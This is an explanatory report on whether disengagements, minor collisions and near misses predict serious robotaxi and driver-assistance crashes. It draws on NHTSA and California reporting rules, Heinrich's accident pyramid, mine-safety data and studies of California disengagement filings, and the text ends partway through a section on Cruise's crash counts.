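# Whether disengagements and minor collisions predict serious robotaxi and driver-assistance crashes

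## What counts as a disengagement, a minor collision and a serious crash?

Automated vehicles are cars and trucks in which software does some or all of the driving. Robotaxis, the best known, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Private cars whose software steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road are far more common.

Robotaxis and driver-assistance systems produce many small events, such as a human taking over from the software or a bumper scraping a parked van, but few crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and its published rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance. Three crashes are too few to show much about which roads, manoeuvres or software versions are dangerous. Regulators, engineers and journalists therefore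 look to the small events, hoping they predict the serious ones. Testing whether they do starts with defining each event and establishing who counts it.

### Who is driving

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body, and the important division is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. At both levels, the human must stay fully engaged. This is driver assistance, and Tesla's Autopilot is a familiar example. From Level 3 up, the software does the whole driving task and is called an automated driving system. At Level 3 a human must still be ready to take back control on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that human while it stays within its limits, and a Level 5 system would have no limits. Robotaxis are Level 4. The same definitions appear in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General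 Order 2021-01* (2025), under which the US road-safety regulator collects crash reports from companies.

NHTSA classifies a prototype by what its maker intends it to become, so a future robotaxi with an employee watching from the driver's seat counts as an automated driving system, although a bystander could easily take it for a Level 2 car. NHTSA warns that under earlier versions of the order, some companies also misreported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse.

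A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its engineers built it for. Its safety record applies only inside that domain. For instance, Waymo's cities get almost no snow, so its mileage is not evidence about driving in snow.

During testing, a safety driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the software, and must be able to take over at once. A remote assistant helps a stuck vehicle from elsewhere by giving it information or a revised goal, but does not drive it. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the testing rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), distinguishes this person from a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. The distinction affects the count of disengagements because the software keeps driving when a remote assistant gives advice, so no switch to human control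 takes place.

### Disengagements

A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control during testing, made by the software or the safety driver. California, which for years required companies to report disengagements, defined them more narrowly. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, counted a deactivation of the autonomous mode only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Turning the system off at the end of a shift did not count. The second condition leaves a good deal to the driver's and the company's judgement, which is one reason comparisons between companies are unreliable.

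California no longer uses that definition. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on April 28, 2026 that the state had adopted new rules with new safety metrics. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported that the draft rules replaced annual disengagement reports with reports of individual incidents. Under the adopted rules, a company that tests with safety drivers must report every month each takeover that responds to a "system failure", meaning a malfunction that stops the software from driving reliably. Degraded performance counts as a failure. The company must report the takeover even if its simulations predict that the car would have avoided a collision without it.

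The old wording covered a takeover by a driver who disliked a manoeuvre when nothing had failed, provided safety required the takeover. The new wording may not. The 2026 figures therefore measure something different from those of earlier years.

### From a scrape to a death

NHTSA defines a crash broadly, as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. A vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's impact.

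Most of what this definition covers is minor. A minor collision here is a contact that injures nobody and does little or no damage, usually at low speed. Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision, is a good physical measure of how minor a collision is, because that change is mostly what injures the people inside. If a car travelling at 30 mph hits an identical parked car and the two move off together at 15 mph, each has a delta-V of 15 mph. If the 30 mph car instead hits the back of one already moving at 28 mph, each has a delta-V of about 1 mph. Waymo reports that 41% of its crashes had a delta-V below 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches.

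Waymo's figure leaves out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, where the car's delta-V would be a misleading measure of severity. A two-tonne car that strikes a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 20 mph loses less than 1 mph from the impact, while the pedestrian's speed changes by nearly 20 mph.

American police rate injuries on a five-letter scale: K for a death, A for an incapacitating injury, B for an evident but lesser injury, C for a possible injury and O for no apparent injury. The officer who writes the crash report picks the letter, usually without a medical examination. A crash takes the letter of the worst-hurt person, whichever vehicle that person was in, if any. Here, a serious crash is one rated K or A, which matches Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse".

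The scale grades only the harm that happened, so a car that runs a red light at 40 mph through an empty junction gets no letter. Safety engineers use a separate concept, serious-injury potential, for whether an event could realistically have killed or maimed someone, whatever harm it did.

### Who keeps the count

Public evidence on these events comes from three places: federal crash reports, California's testing reports, and the mileage that a company chooses to publish.

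The federal reports are the broadest. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact, so that a crash is still covered when a human takes over at the last moment. What they must report depends on the level of automation.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
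|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital for treatment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| An air bag deploys in any vehicle | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Any vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the reporting company's vehicle crashed alone or struck another vehicle or an object | Monthly | No report |

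These filings omit all minor collisions involving Level 2 systems, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio of minor to serious crashes for driver assistance. They include nearly all minor robotaxi collisions, and the main gap is those in which another driver taps a stopped robotaxi and does a few hundred dollars' damage.

The duty to report also depends on when the company has notice of a crash, which can come from the vehicle's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or the press. A robotaxi operator runs its own fleet and sees its sensor logs, but a carmaker whose customers own the cars may hear of a crash late or never.

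These thresholds come from the third amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025. NHTSA said it aimed to keep the safety benefits of reporting while cutting unnecessary burdens. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* judged that the amendment kept the order's structure but significantly eased some duties. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash. In 2021 they had one, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The current text also includes the $1,000 threshold and the waiver for Level 2 tow-aways, so a fall in filings after June 2025 does not necessarily mean that the roads got safer.

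The order also lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. An outsider would want these items to tell whether two crashes had the same cause. NHTSA also does not ask companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive.

California requires annual reports of miles driven alongside takeovers, but only from companies in its testing programme. The reports that California DMV (2026) released in February cover more than 9 million miles driven under testing permits between December 2024 and November 2025. Level 2 cars are excluded because California's definition of an autonomous vehicle begins at Level 3. The new rules add monthly reports of hard braking and of vehicles that stop in a live traffic lane and need a human to drive or retrieve them. The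 DMV defines hard braking as a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and reduces speed by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. These duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect. They should in time produce a record of near misses, which neither the old disengagement reports nor the federal filings provide.

The most important company mileage data are Waymo's. Waymo voluntarily publishes its rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle, for each city. It pairs them with its federal crash filings and lists the report numbers so that others can check its figures. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was legally parked, because police data on human drivers exclude them too. To decide whether a crash was serious, Waymo requests the police report, and it marks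 the severity as unknown if the report doesn't arrive in time.

### Why a count needs miles

A raw count of crashes mostly reflects how far a fleet has driven, or its exposure. Waymo's rates and mileage imply about 52 crashes with a reported injury over 92 million miles in Phoenix, and about 7 over just under 9 million miles in Atlanta. Phoenix looks safer per mile despite its higher count, with 0.56 of these crashes per million miles compared with 0.81 in Atlanta.

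But human drivers in the two places do not crash equally often either. Waymo's human benchmark, the rate it would expect from human drivers on comparable roads, is 1.95 per million miles for Phoenix and 6.44 for Atlanta. Against local humans Waymo does better in Atlanta, with an 87% reduction to Phoenix's 71%. The order has now flipped twice with no change in the crashes themselves. (Seven crashes is also a small number, and the Atlanta figure could move a good deal.)

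A benchmark is more useful the more closely it matches the fleet. Waymo builds its own from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the first number makes its crash rate look about 1.7 times as high, relative to human drivers, as it is.

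The comparison between robotaxis and human drivers is weakest for minor collisions. Robotaxi companies must report nearly every scrape, while human drivers leave most of theirs unreported. Waymo gives two figures, 60% and 69.7%, for the share of human property-damage crashes that are never reported to police, and credits both to the same NHTSA study. It offers no human benchmark for collisions below 1 mph delta-V, because nobody can estimate one with much certainty. Any claim that robotaxis have "more fender-benders per serious crash" than human drivers must first account for this difference in reporting.

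### Two things a small event might predict

If one fleet scrapes other cars twice as often per mile as another, concluding that it will also kill people twice as often is a rate prediction. This inference requires mileage data and a fairly stable ratio between scrapes and deaths. The accident pyramid, an old idea from industrial safety, is based on the claim that such a ratio exists.

Suppose a test car moving at walking pace hits a chain hung across a driveway, and nobody is hurt. The log shows that the sensors detected the chain but the software discarded the signal as noise. At 40 mph, with a lowered crossing barrier in place of the chain, the same fault could kill someone. The collision with the chain is a mechanism warning. It is also a precursor, meaning an earlier, less harmful event with the same cause as a later serious one. One event is enough for a mechanism warning, and the number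 of miles driven hardly matters, but someone has to examine the log and the software version.

Minor events might predict the rate of serious crashes or warn of a specific cause, and each claim needs its own test. A fleet may rarely scrape anything yet have one lethal fault, or scrape constantly in car parks in ways that could never hurt anyone. The test for rate prediction is whether fleets, cities or years with more minor events per mile also have more serious crashes per mile. The test for mechanism warning is whether the records from before a serious crash include an event with the same cause, and whether anyone could have picked it out at the time from the hundreds that led to nothing.

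## Do minor accidents foretell fatal ones at work and among human drivers?

The accident pyramid comes from Herbert William Heinrich, who worked on accident prevention at the Travelers Insurance Company in the 1920s. Travelers published Heinrich's *The foundation of a major injury* (1929), and his textbook *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) made the idea famous. He estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers have since drawn this 1:29:300 ratio as a triangle or pyramid with the major injury at the top.

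### What Heinrich claimed

The ratio reflected Heinrich's view of how injuries happen. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a talk to insurance statisticians, he split each case into a cause, an accident and an injury. For example, a worker ignores a safety rule (the cause), collides with a fixed object (the accident) and breaks an arm (the injury). Heinrich thought that data on the injury, including its severity, helped insurers set premiums but did little to help engineers prevent the next one, because engineers needed to know the cause. If stumbles that end in bruises start the same way as those that end in fractured skulls, the bruises are more useful to study because they are much more common.

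The common-cause hypothesis holds that harmless and serious accidents have the same causes. This could be true without a fixed ratio between the two, and there could be a fixed ratio without shared causes. A factory might have one crane failure for every 300 paper cuts, year after year, but studying paper cuts would not help prevent crane failures. Two kinds of accident might also share a cause while the ratio between them changes with the speed of the machinery.

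The source of Heinrich's numbers is unclear. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried to find the research files and failed. Even Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of the textbook, had only the earlier editions to work from, and those are inconsistent. Heinrich referred only to an "absorbing study" in the first three, then specified over 5,000 cases in the fourth, published 28 years after the first. In the first edition, he wrote that all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second he dropped that claim and called them "similar", and in the third he added that they were accidents "involving the same person". He gave no reason for the changes and mentioned no new data.

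Manuele doubts that Heinrich's data ever existed. At Heinrich's ratio, a study of 5,000 accidents would include more than 4,500 in which nobody got hurt, and firms rarely recorded such accidents. This doesn't prove that the data never existed, since Heinrich could have commissioned a special survey, but either way nobody can check the ratio.

At the top of the triangle are "major" injuries, which Heinrich defined as any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner. A "minor" injury was a scratch or bruise that needed first aid. He said that most of his major injuries were neither deaths nor fractures. So even if 1:29:300 were exactly right, it would not be a ratio of small accidents to deaths.

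### Why no ratio holds

Frank Bird, who directed engineering services at the Insurance Company of North America, made a new estimate of the ratio in the late 1960s from 1,753,498 accidents at 297 companies. His ratio was 1:10:30:600, with a new tier for accidents that damaged only property. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) compares it with two British studies from the 1970s. Fletcher studied 50 plants belonging to one multinational, and Tye used reports from 2,000 enterprises.

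| Study | Top tier | Minor injuries | First aid only | Property damage only | No injury or damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 major injury | 29 | – | – | 300 |
| Bird, 1969 | 1 major injury | 10 | – | 30 | 600 |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 1 major injury | 19 | – | 175, including near misses | – |
| Tye, 1975 | 1 death | 3 | 50 | 80 | 400 |

Different definitions explain some of this spread, but the ratio also changes within a single series of surveys. Britain's Labour Force Survey found about 7 injuries that led to three days or less off work for every major injury in 1990, and 13 in 1995–96. The ratio varies even more between industries. British construction had 3,569 accidents without injury for each reportable injury, and oil production had 126. Rebbitt still thinks a company can learn something from its own ratio over time, for example that a contractor has stopped reporting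 small accidents, but he doesn't think a ratio from one industry can be applied to another.

In the United States, deaths at work have not fallen in proportion to minor injuries, as they would if the ratio between them were fixed. Krause's *A New Paradigm for Fatality Prevention* cites federal figures in which nonfatal injuries fell 51% between 1993 and 2007 while fatal ones fell only 24%, leaving about a third fewer recorded injuries for each death. Manuele found a similar pattern in workers' compensation claims between 1999 and 2003, when claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

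Both comparisons are vulnerable to underreporting, because a company can leave a sprained wrist out of its log but can hardly hide a death. Pressure to report fewer injuries would therefore produce this pattern even if the true ratio never changed. Underreporting might also help explain an odd result that Rebbitt cites from the construction industry, where higher injury rates go with lower death rates. A state whose builders report every injury will appear to have more injuries, though its sites may well be better run.

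The best-known argument against the pyramid comes from disasters at sites with excellent injury records. At BP's Texas City refinery, the reportable injury rate was at an all-time low in 2005, a third of the industry's, when an explosion killed 15 people. Many of the dead had just come back from a lunch celebrating the site's safety record, according to Loud (2016), a safety consultant who collected several such cases. The Deepwater Horizon drilling platform had gone seven years without a lost-time injury, and executives were on board to congratulate the crew, when it exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people.

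Loud's cases show that an injury rate can give no indication of a lethal hazard. Investigators at Texas City found that the refinery had put off maintenance on safety-critical equipment and tolerated procedures that didn't work. Neither problem necessarily causes many cuts or sprains before an explosion. The cases can't show that a low injury rate is a bad sign, because Loud picked them for being disasters, and many plants with low rates never explode.

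Paul Difford partly defends Heinrich, and replied to Manuele that nobody has produced evidence that Heinrich was wrong. But according to Rebbitt, Difford also rejects the idea that deaths fall in proportion to minor injuries and questions whether all accidents share causes. He does defend the advice to investigate accidents for causes they might have in common. This is much closer to using minor accidents as warnings of what could cause serious ones than to using them to predict the rate of serious ones.

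### Counting only the events that could have killed

Safety engineers responded by sorting minor events by how badly they could have hurt someone. This is the serious-injury-and-fatality approach. Krause, who ran a consultancy that advised companies on it, gives the example of one worker who gets a small cut from brushing against a desk and another who falls from a height and is lucky to get only a small cut. Both cuts count the same in an injury log, but only the fall has serious-injury potential, because somebody who repeats it will probably be badly hurt.

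Krause calls any such event a precursor, whether or not a serious one follows. He finds that precursors cluster in certain kinds of work, such as lifting operations, entering confined spaces, working at height or operating mobile equipment. They also cluster during departures from routine, such as emergency shutdowns or unexpected maintenance. Manuele, a critic of the pyramid, agrees that frequent small accidents may be informative where a high-energy source is present, such as a moving vehicle or a live cable.

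Krause says that only a subset of minor injuries are precursors, but he doesn't say how large it is. The share depends heavily on which accidents are recorded. In US mines it looks large. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, counted 22,140 reportable accidents that injured nobody, and about 75% of them were falls of the mine roof or working face that could easily have killed someone. But mines only have to report an accident without injury if it appears on a list of alarming events, including roof falls, explosions, fires and floods. A warehouse that recorded every minor injury would find a much lower share.

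A drawback of this approach is that someone has to judge how serious each incident could have been. Counting injuries is fairly mechanical, but two investigators may disagree about whether a fall "could realistically" have killed someone because they imagine slightly different circumstances. A manager whose bonus is at stake may also rate the fall as less dangerous.

### A test on 27,446 mines

Yorio and Moore, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, ran the most direct of the pyramid tests discussed here. Earlier ratios mostly pooled accidents from many workplaces, which can't show whether people later die at the same workplaces where the small accidents happen. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 individual mines from 2000 to 2012, using the federal mine safety regulator's records. Nearly half were sand and gravel operations and a fifth were coal mines. In 668 cases,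 a mine had at least one death in a given year.

For each mine and year, they counted four kinds of event: permanently disabling injuries, injuries that led to lost working days or restricted duty, other reportable injuries, and reportable accidents with no injury. They used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how strongly each count predicted a death at the same mine the following year. The results are odds ratios, so 1.10 means that each extra event was associated with 10% higher odds of a death the next year.

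| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio, on its own | Odds ratio, holding constant hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Accident with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

In the first column, every kind of small event predicts deaths, as Heinrich would expect, mostly because mines with more workers have more minor injuries and more deaths. Mines with a death in a given year had averaged 5.48 lost-day injuries the year before, compared with 0.53 at the other mines. Once Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked, the two middle categories, which contain most of the injuries, no longer helped predict deaths.

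Disabling injuries and accidents with no injury, the two ends of the scale, still predicted deaths. Disabling injuries are not surprising, since they are nearly fatal accidents already. For accidents with no injury, the odds ratio was 1.02 per accident, so twenty more of them would go with odds of a death about 50% higher. Per hour worked, mines about to have a fatal year had nearly seven times as many no-injury accidents as other mines, but only about twice as many lost-day injuries. Yorio and Moore speculate that roof falls predict deaths because roof falls also cause deaths. The potential of some accidents to cause serious injury would explain the pattern well, but they did not examine the causes of the accidents, so they did not test the common-cause hypothesis.

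The answer also changed with the definition of severity. In the regulator's own categories, an injury with no lost days was a slightly better predictor than one with lost days, the reverse of what the pyramid implies. When severity was measured by the number of days lost or restricted, the odds of a death rose with it. After allowing for hours worked, mines that had lost 1 to 16 days in a year were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines that had lost none. The odds were 1.75 times as high for mines that had lost 17 to 100 days and 2.69 times as high for those above 100 days.

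These results are a little too neat, because Yorio and Moore picked the cut-offs after trying various groupings to see where the effect jumped. Total days lost also combines the number of people hurt with how badly they were hurt. The average number of days lost per accident separates the two better, and on that measure only mines averaging more than 10 days stood out, with 1.64 times the odds of a death. Yorio and Moore conclude that reducing small accidents should reduce deaths by an "unknown proportion". Even this goes a bit beyond their evidence. A mine with bad rock will have more roof falls and more deaths, and preventing minor injuries there would not make the roof less likely to fall.

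### Near crashes and hard braking

Road-safety researchers, like mine inspectors, have few serious accidents to study, since a given junction may go years without a serious crash. In the 1980s the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for roadside observers who counted conflicts, or moments when road users nearly collided. Sensors later let researchers do this from inside the car. In naturalistic driving studies, they fit instruments to ordinary people's cars and record everyday driving. NHTSA published an early example, the 100-Car Study, in 2006, and it made near crashes a standard unit of analysis.

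Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, and his colleagues used near crashes to study distracted driving. They proposed that near crashes can serve as a surrogate for crashes only if the two have similar causal mechanisms and their frequencies are strongly correlated. These conditions correspond to the common-cause hypothesis and the rate claim, but a surrogate must satisfy both. In practice, researchers mostly check the correlation, because comparing mechanisms requires detailed crash investigation.

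In *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), Li, Shahane and colleagues, a mostly Google team that included Guo, checked the correlation using hard-braking events from cars navigating with Android Auto in September 2025. They compared these events with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia, about 1.7 million crashes on some 166,000 road segments. The main appeal of hard braking as a measure is that it occurred on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did.

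The model estimates the expected number of crashes on a road segment by multiplying the segment's exposure (traffic volume times length times years) by a crash rate. That rate depends on how often cars brake hard there and on the type of road, number of lanes, ramps and other features. In both states, segments with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile, and the association was statistically significant.

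But the effect is much larger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate is 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If this is the natural logarithm, a road with ten times as much hard braking has about 70% more crashes in Virginia and about 5% more in California. With this much data, even a 5% difference is statistically significant, so significance is little guide to how useful the measure would be. Li and colleagues call hard braking a reliable proxy for crash risk, which seems reasonable for Virginia but overstated for California.

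The main example is a stretch of California freeway where traffic joining US-101 from another freeway has to cross traffic leaving it within about 100 metres. It has had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and cars brake hard there over 70 times as often as on the average California freeway. In the California model, that much hard braking raises the expected crash rate by only about 9%, while having a ramp multiplies it by about 3.5. Hard braking and ramps tend to occur together, so the model's estimate for ramps may include some of the effect of braking. Still, the road layout alone would have suggested that this was a bad place to merge.

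Two further limits affect how far these findings apply to automated vehicles. Li and colleagues did not separate crashes by severity, so they showed only that places with more hard braking have more crashes, most of which are presumably minor. They also compared one month of braking with a decade of earlier crashes, so they could detect only lasting factors, such as road layout and local driving habits. Because their result compares roads, it doesn't show that a fleet that brakes hard more often than another on the same roads will crash more often. A cautious robotaxi might brake hard in order to avoid crashes.

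### From near miss to contact

Testing whether near misses correlate with crashes requires a record of crashes. Extreme value estimation is meant to produce a crash rate from near misses alone, by measuring how close each one came to a collision and extrapolating to contact. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

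The usual measure of closeness is time-to-collision, the time left before two vehicles touch if both keep the same speed and direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 2 seconds. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (COR stands for crash occurrence risk), Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) applied the method to 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, using recordings by Level 4 test vehicles. They treated each vehicle as a rectangle of its true size, because a model that treats cars as points or circles misjudges turns and sideswipes.

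The method starts by cutting the recordings into short windows and keeping only the smallest time-to-collision in each. It then reverses the sign, so that closer calls have higher values and contact sits at zero. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values drawn from many independent windows follow a known family of curves, the generalized extreme value distribution:

$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

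Here G(x) is the probability that a window's closest call is no closer than x. The location μ marks roughly where the closest calls centre, the scale σ is how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. Researchers estimate all three from the near misses. The probability of a crash in a window is then the part of the curve at or beyond contact:

$$P(\text{crash}) = 1 - G(0)$$

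Adding this up over all the windows and dividing by the observation time gives an expected crash rate.

An invented example shows how much the estimated crash risk depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the closest call in a typical window is about 2 seconds (μ = −2), with a scale of 0.5 seconds. If ξ is zero (the formula's limiting case), the chance of a crash per window is about 1.8%. If ξ is −0.2, the chance is about 0.03%, more than fifty times lower. If ξ is −0.25, the curve ends exactly at zero, and the model gives crashes no chance of happening. Telling such similar shapes apart takes a great deal of data, and the near misses that would distinguish them are the rarest ones.

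The method also assumes that the windows are independent and come from the same distribution, or from distributions whose differences the model captures. Anis and colleagues let the location and scale vary with the road layout and with the vehicles' relative speed and distance. Time-to-collision is calculated as if nobody changes course, and in their version each vehicle holds its acceleration and steering constant. Their recordings deliberately over-sample unusual moments and those with many interactions, so the estimates don't describe average traffic. They say the result is a measure of risk extrapolated from near misses, not a prediction of observed crashes.

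The most important assumption in estimating serious crashes from near misses is that a crash is a near miss that came a little closer. This is plausible when two alert drivers misjudge a gap. But a near miss often doesn't become a crash because somebody brakes or swerves in time, and some of the worst crashes happen when nobody does. A driver who falls asleep and drifts across the centre line may have had no series of increasingly close calls beforehand, so a curve fitted to other people's near misses contains very little information about him. The same is true of software that never detects the object in front of it. Even where the assumption holds, the curve only estimates how often vehicles collide, not how severe the collisions are. Time-to-collision is zero at the moment of impact whether the vehicle is travelling at 2 mph or 50 mph, so estimating serious crashes also requires a model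 of speed and injury.

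## Do disengagement rates predict crashes?

California's disengagement reports are the main public record of anything like a near miss in automated driving. From 2014 until the DMV dropped the reports in 2026, companies testing in the state reported how many miles they drove autonomously and how often a human took over. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. The ranking makes sense if each takeover prevented a crash. In that case, companies with more frequent takeovers should also crash more, at least once they remove their safety drivers.

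### What companies had to report

California's old rule counted a deactivation if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. For driverless cars, it counted a deactivation needed to protect the vehicle, its occupants or the public. The full wording appears in the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing. The rule applied only to testing. A company with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, didn't have to file, so much of Waymo's driving in California never entered the reports.

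The phrase "safe operation" left companies a lot of discretion, because the definition set no threshold for how likely a crash had to be. A driver has a second or two to decide whether to take over, and afterwards someone at the company decides whether safety required it. The filings also varied in detail, and not every company listed its individual disengagements. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) spent more than three months turning them into usable data for *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, partly because some were handwritten.

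Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, counted about 39,000 disengagements in 14 million miles between 2019 and 2022, or roughly one every 360 miles. Test drivers started 77% of them. The most common cause, at 39%, was "operator takeover", which doesn't explain why the operator took over. Sinha, Vu and colleagues (2021), in *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle*, cite an earlier analysis that found rates ranging from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile between companies. That 15,000-fold range is probably wider than the real differences in how dangerous the companies' software was.

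### A cautious tester and a lax one

In an invented example of how the ranking can go wrong, companies A and B each test for 100,000 miles. A drives downtown, where its cars meet 2,000 tricky situations, such as a double-parked van blocking an oncoming bus. Its software mishandles 2% of these situations. A tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, so they catch every error but also take over in 160 situations the software would have handled.

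B drives in a quiet suburb and meets only 200 tricky situations, but its software mishandles 10% of them. B tells its drivers to intervene only when a collision looks imminent, and they catch half of the errors.

| | Company A, downtown | Company B, suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Tricky situations | 2,000 | 200 |
| Software errors | 40 | 20 |
| Errors the driver caught | 40 | 10 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 160 | 0 |
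| Reported disengagements | 200 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | 10,000 |
| Errors nobody caught | 0 | 10 |

B's software is five times as likely as A's to mishandle a tricky situation, even though B appears twenty times better by disengagement rate. B also had ten uncaught errors, any of which could have caused a crash. If both companies removed their drivers, B would make half as many errors as A if each stayed on its current streets, but 200 errors to A's 40 if B moved downtown.

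A could also improve its figure without changing anything on the road. If its engineers reviewed the 160 precautionary takeovers and decided that safety had not required them, A would report only 40 disengagements, or one per 2,500 miles.

The same reasoning works as a formula. Let s be the number of tricky situations per mile and m the share that the software mishandles. Let c be the share of those errors that the driver catches, and q the share of well-handled situations in which the driver takes over anyway. Disengagements per mile are then

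$$d = s\,[\,mc + (1-m)\,q\,]$$

If a fraction k of uncaught errors ends in a crash, the software causes this many crashes per mile during testing:

$$x = s\,m\,(1-c)\,k$$

Harder streets and worse software normally raise both disengagement and crash rates. A more alert driver (a higher c) disengages more often and crashes less, while a more nervous one (a higher q) disengages more often without changing the crash rate. So the two rates could rise together or move in opposite directions, depending on whether companies differ more in their software and streets or in their drivers.

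### What the studies measured

The early studies mostly compared crashes with miles. According to Sinha, Vu and colleagues, two of them, by Dixit and colleagues in 2016 and Favarò and colleagues in 2017, found that crashes were strongly correlated with autonomous miles. Cars that drive further have more of every kind of event, so a correlation between total disengagements and total crashes would mostly reflect the amount of driving, as with the larger mines in Yorio and Moore's data.

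Khattak, Fontaine and Smith (2021), in *Exploratory Investigation of Disengagements and Crashes in Autonomous Vehicles Under Mixed Traffic*, came closest to linking disengagements and crashes directly. They sorted events in California's filings into disengagements with a crash, disengagements without a crash, and crashes without a disengagement. They then fitted a nested logit model, which estimates how various factors shift the odds between categories when some categories are more alike than others. They also fitted endogenous switching models, which allow for unmeasured factors that affect both disengagements and crashes. For instance, a chaotic junction may cause both even if neither leads to the other.

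Software failures and the behaviour of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. Cars also disengaged less often as the technology matured, with a marginal effect of 8%. Khattak and his co-authors concluded that disengagements are part of how automated vehicles stay safe. This seems plausible, since most takeovers end without a crash, but it is of little help in judging whether disengagement rates predict crashes. All three outcomes in the model are events, so it leaves out the miles on which nothing happened. It can be used to estimate whether an event is more likely to be a takeover or a crash, but not whether a fleet with twice as many takeovers per mile has more crashes per mile.

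Sinha, Vu and colleagues instead modelled whether a crash injured someone, using 259 crashes reported between October 2014 and June 2020, of which 35 caused injuries. Among crashes where the level of damage to the automated vehicle was recorded, 79% caused it little or no damage and about 1% caused major damage. Of the several machine-learning classifiers they tried, bagging, which combines many models trained on random samples of the data, was best at separating injury crashes from the rest.

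But the 15 explanatory variables came from the crash reports and described, for example, the type of collision, the road and the other vehicle. They did not include a company's disengagement rate. Even if they had, 35 injuries are too few for 15 variables, given the common rule of thumb that a model needs about ten events for each. Impact speed matters a great deal for injury, but the data on it are also poor. The injury paper reports that relative speed is missing for 176 of the 259 crashes, whereas the dataset paper reports that it is present for 176. The injury paper is probably right, because the dataset paper also says that only a few manufacturers reported relative speed.

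Boggs's 2019 University of Tennessee dissertation, *Harnessing Crash and Disengagement Data to Analyze the Safety Performances*, treats disengagements as near-miss crashes because the operator makes a crash less likely by regaining control. It models rear-end crashes, injury crashes and disengagements separately. A later paper by Boggs and colleagues estimated which factors lead the software, rather than the driver, to start a disengagement. In that model, each extra month of testing raised the probability that the software started it by 1.4 percentage points.

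These models can show where and why takeovers happen, but they rest on the assumption that a takeover is a near miss. To meet the standard Guo and his colleagues proposed for near crashes among human drivers, takeovers would need to share causes with crashes and correlate strongly with them. Separate models of takeovers and crashes can't establish that correlation.

None of these studies used serious crashes as an outcome, and the closest any came was injury of any severity. A study of serious crashes would have had very few to work with. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted only seven crashes with serious injuries and two deaths nationwide in the reports that companies had sent to NHTSA since 2021.

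### Crashes without a takeover

In 2017 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drove far fewer autonomous miles in California than Waymo but reported more crashes. Another driver was at fault in most of the crashes that companies reported to California, so Cruise's higher count doesn't necessarily mean that its safety drivers missed more software errors.

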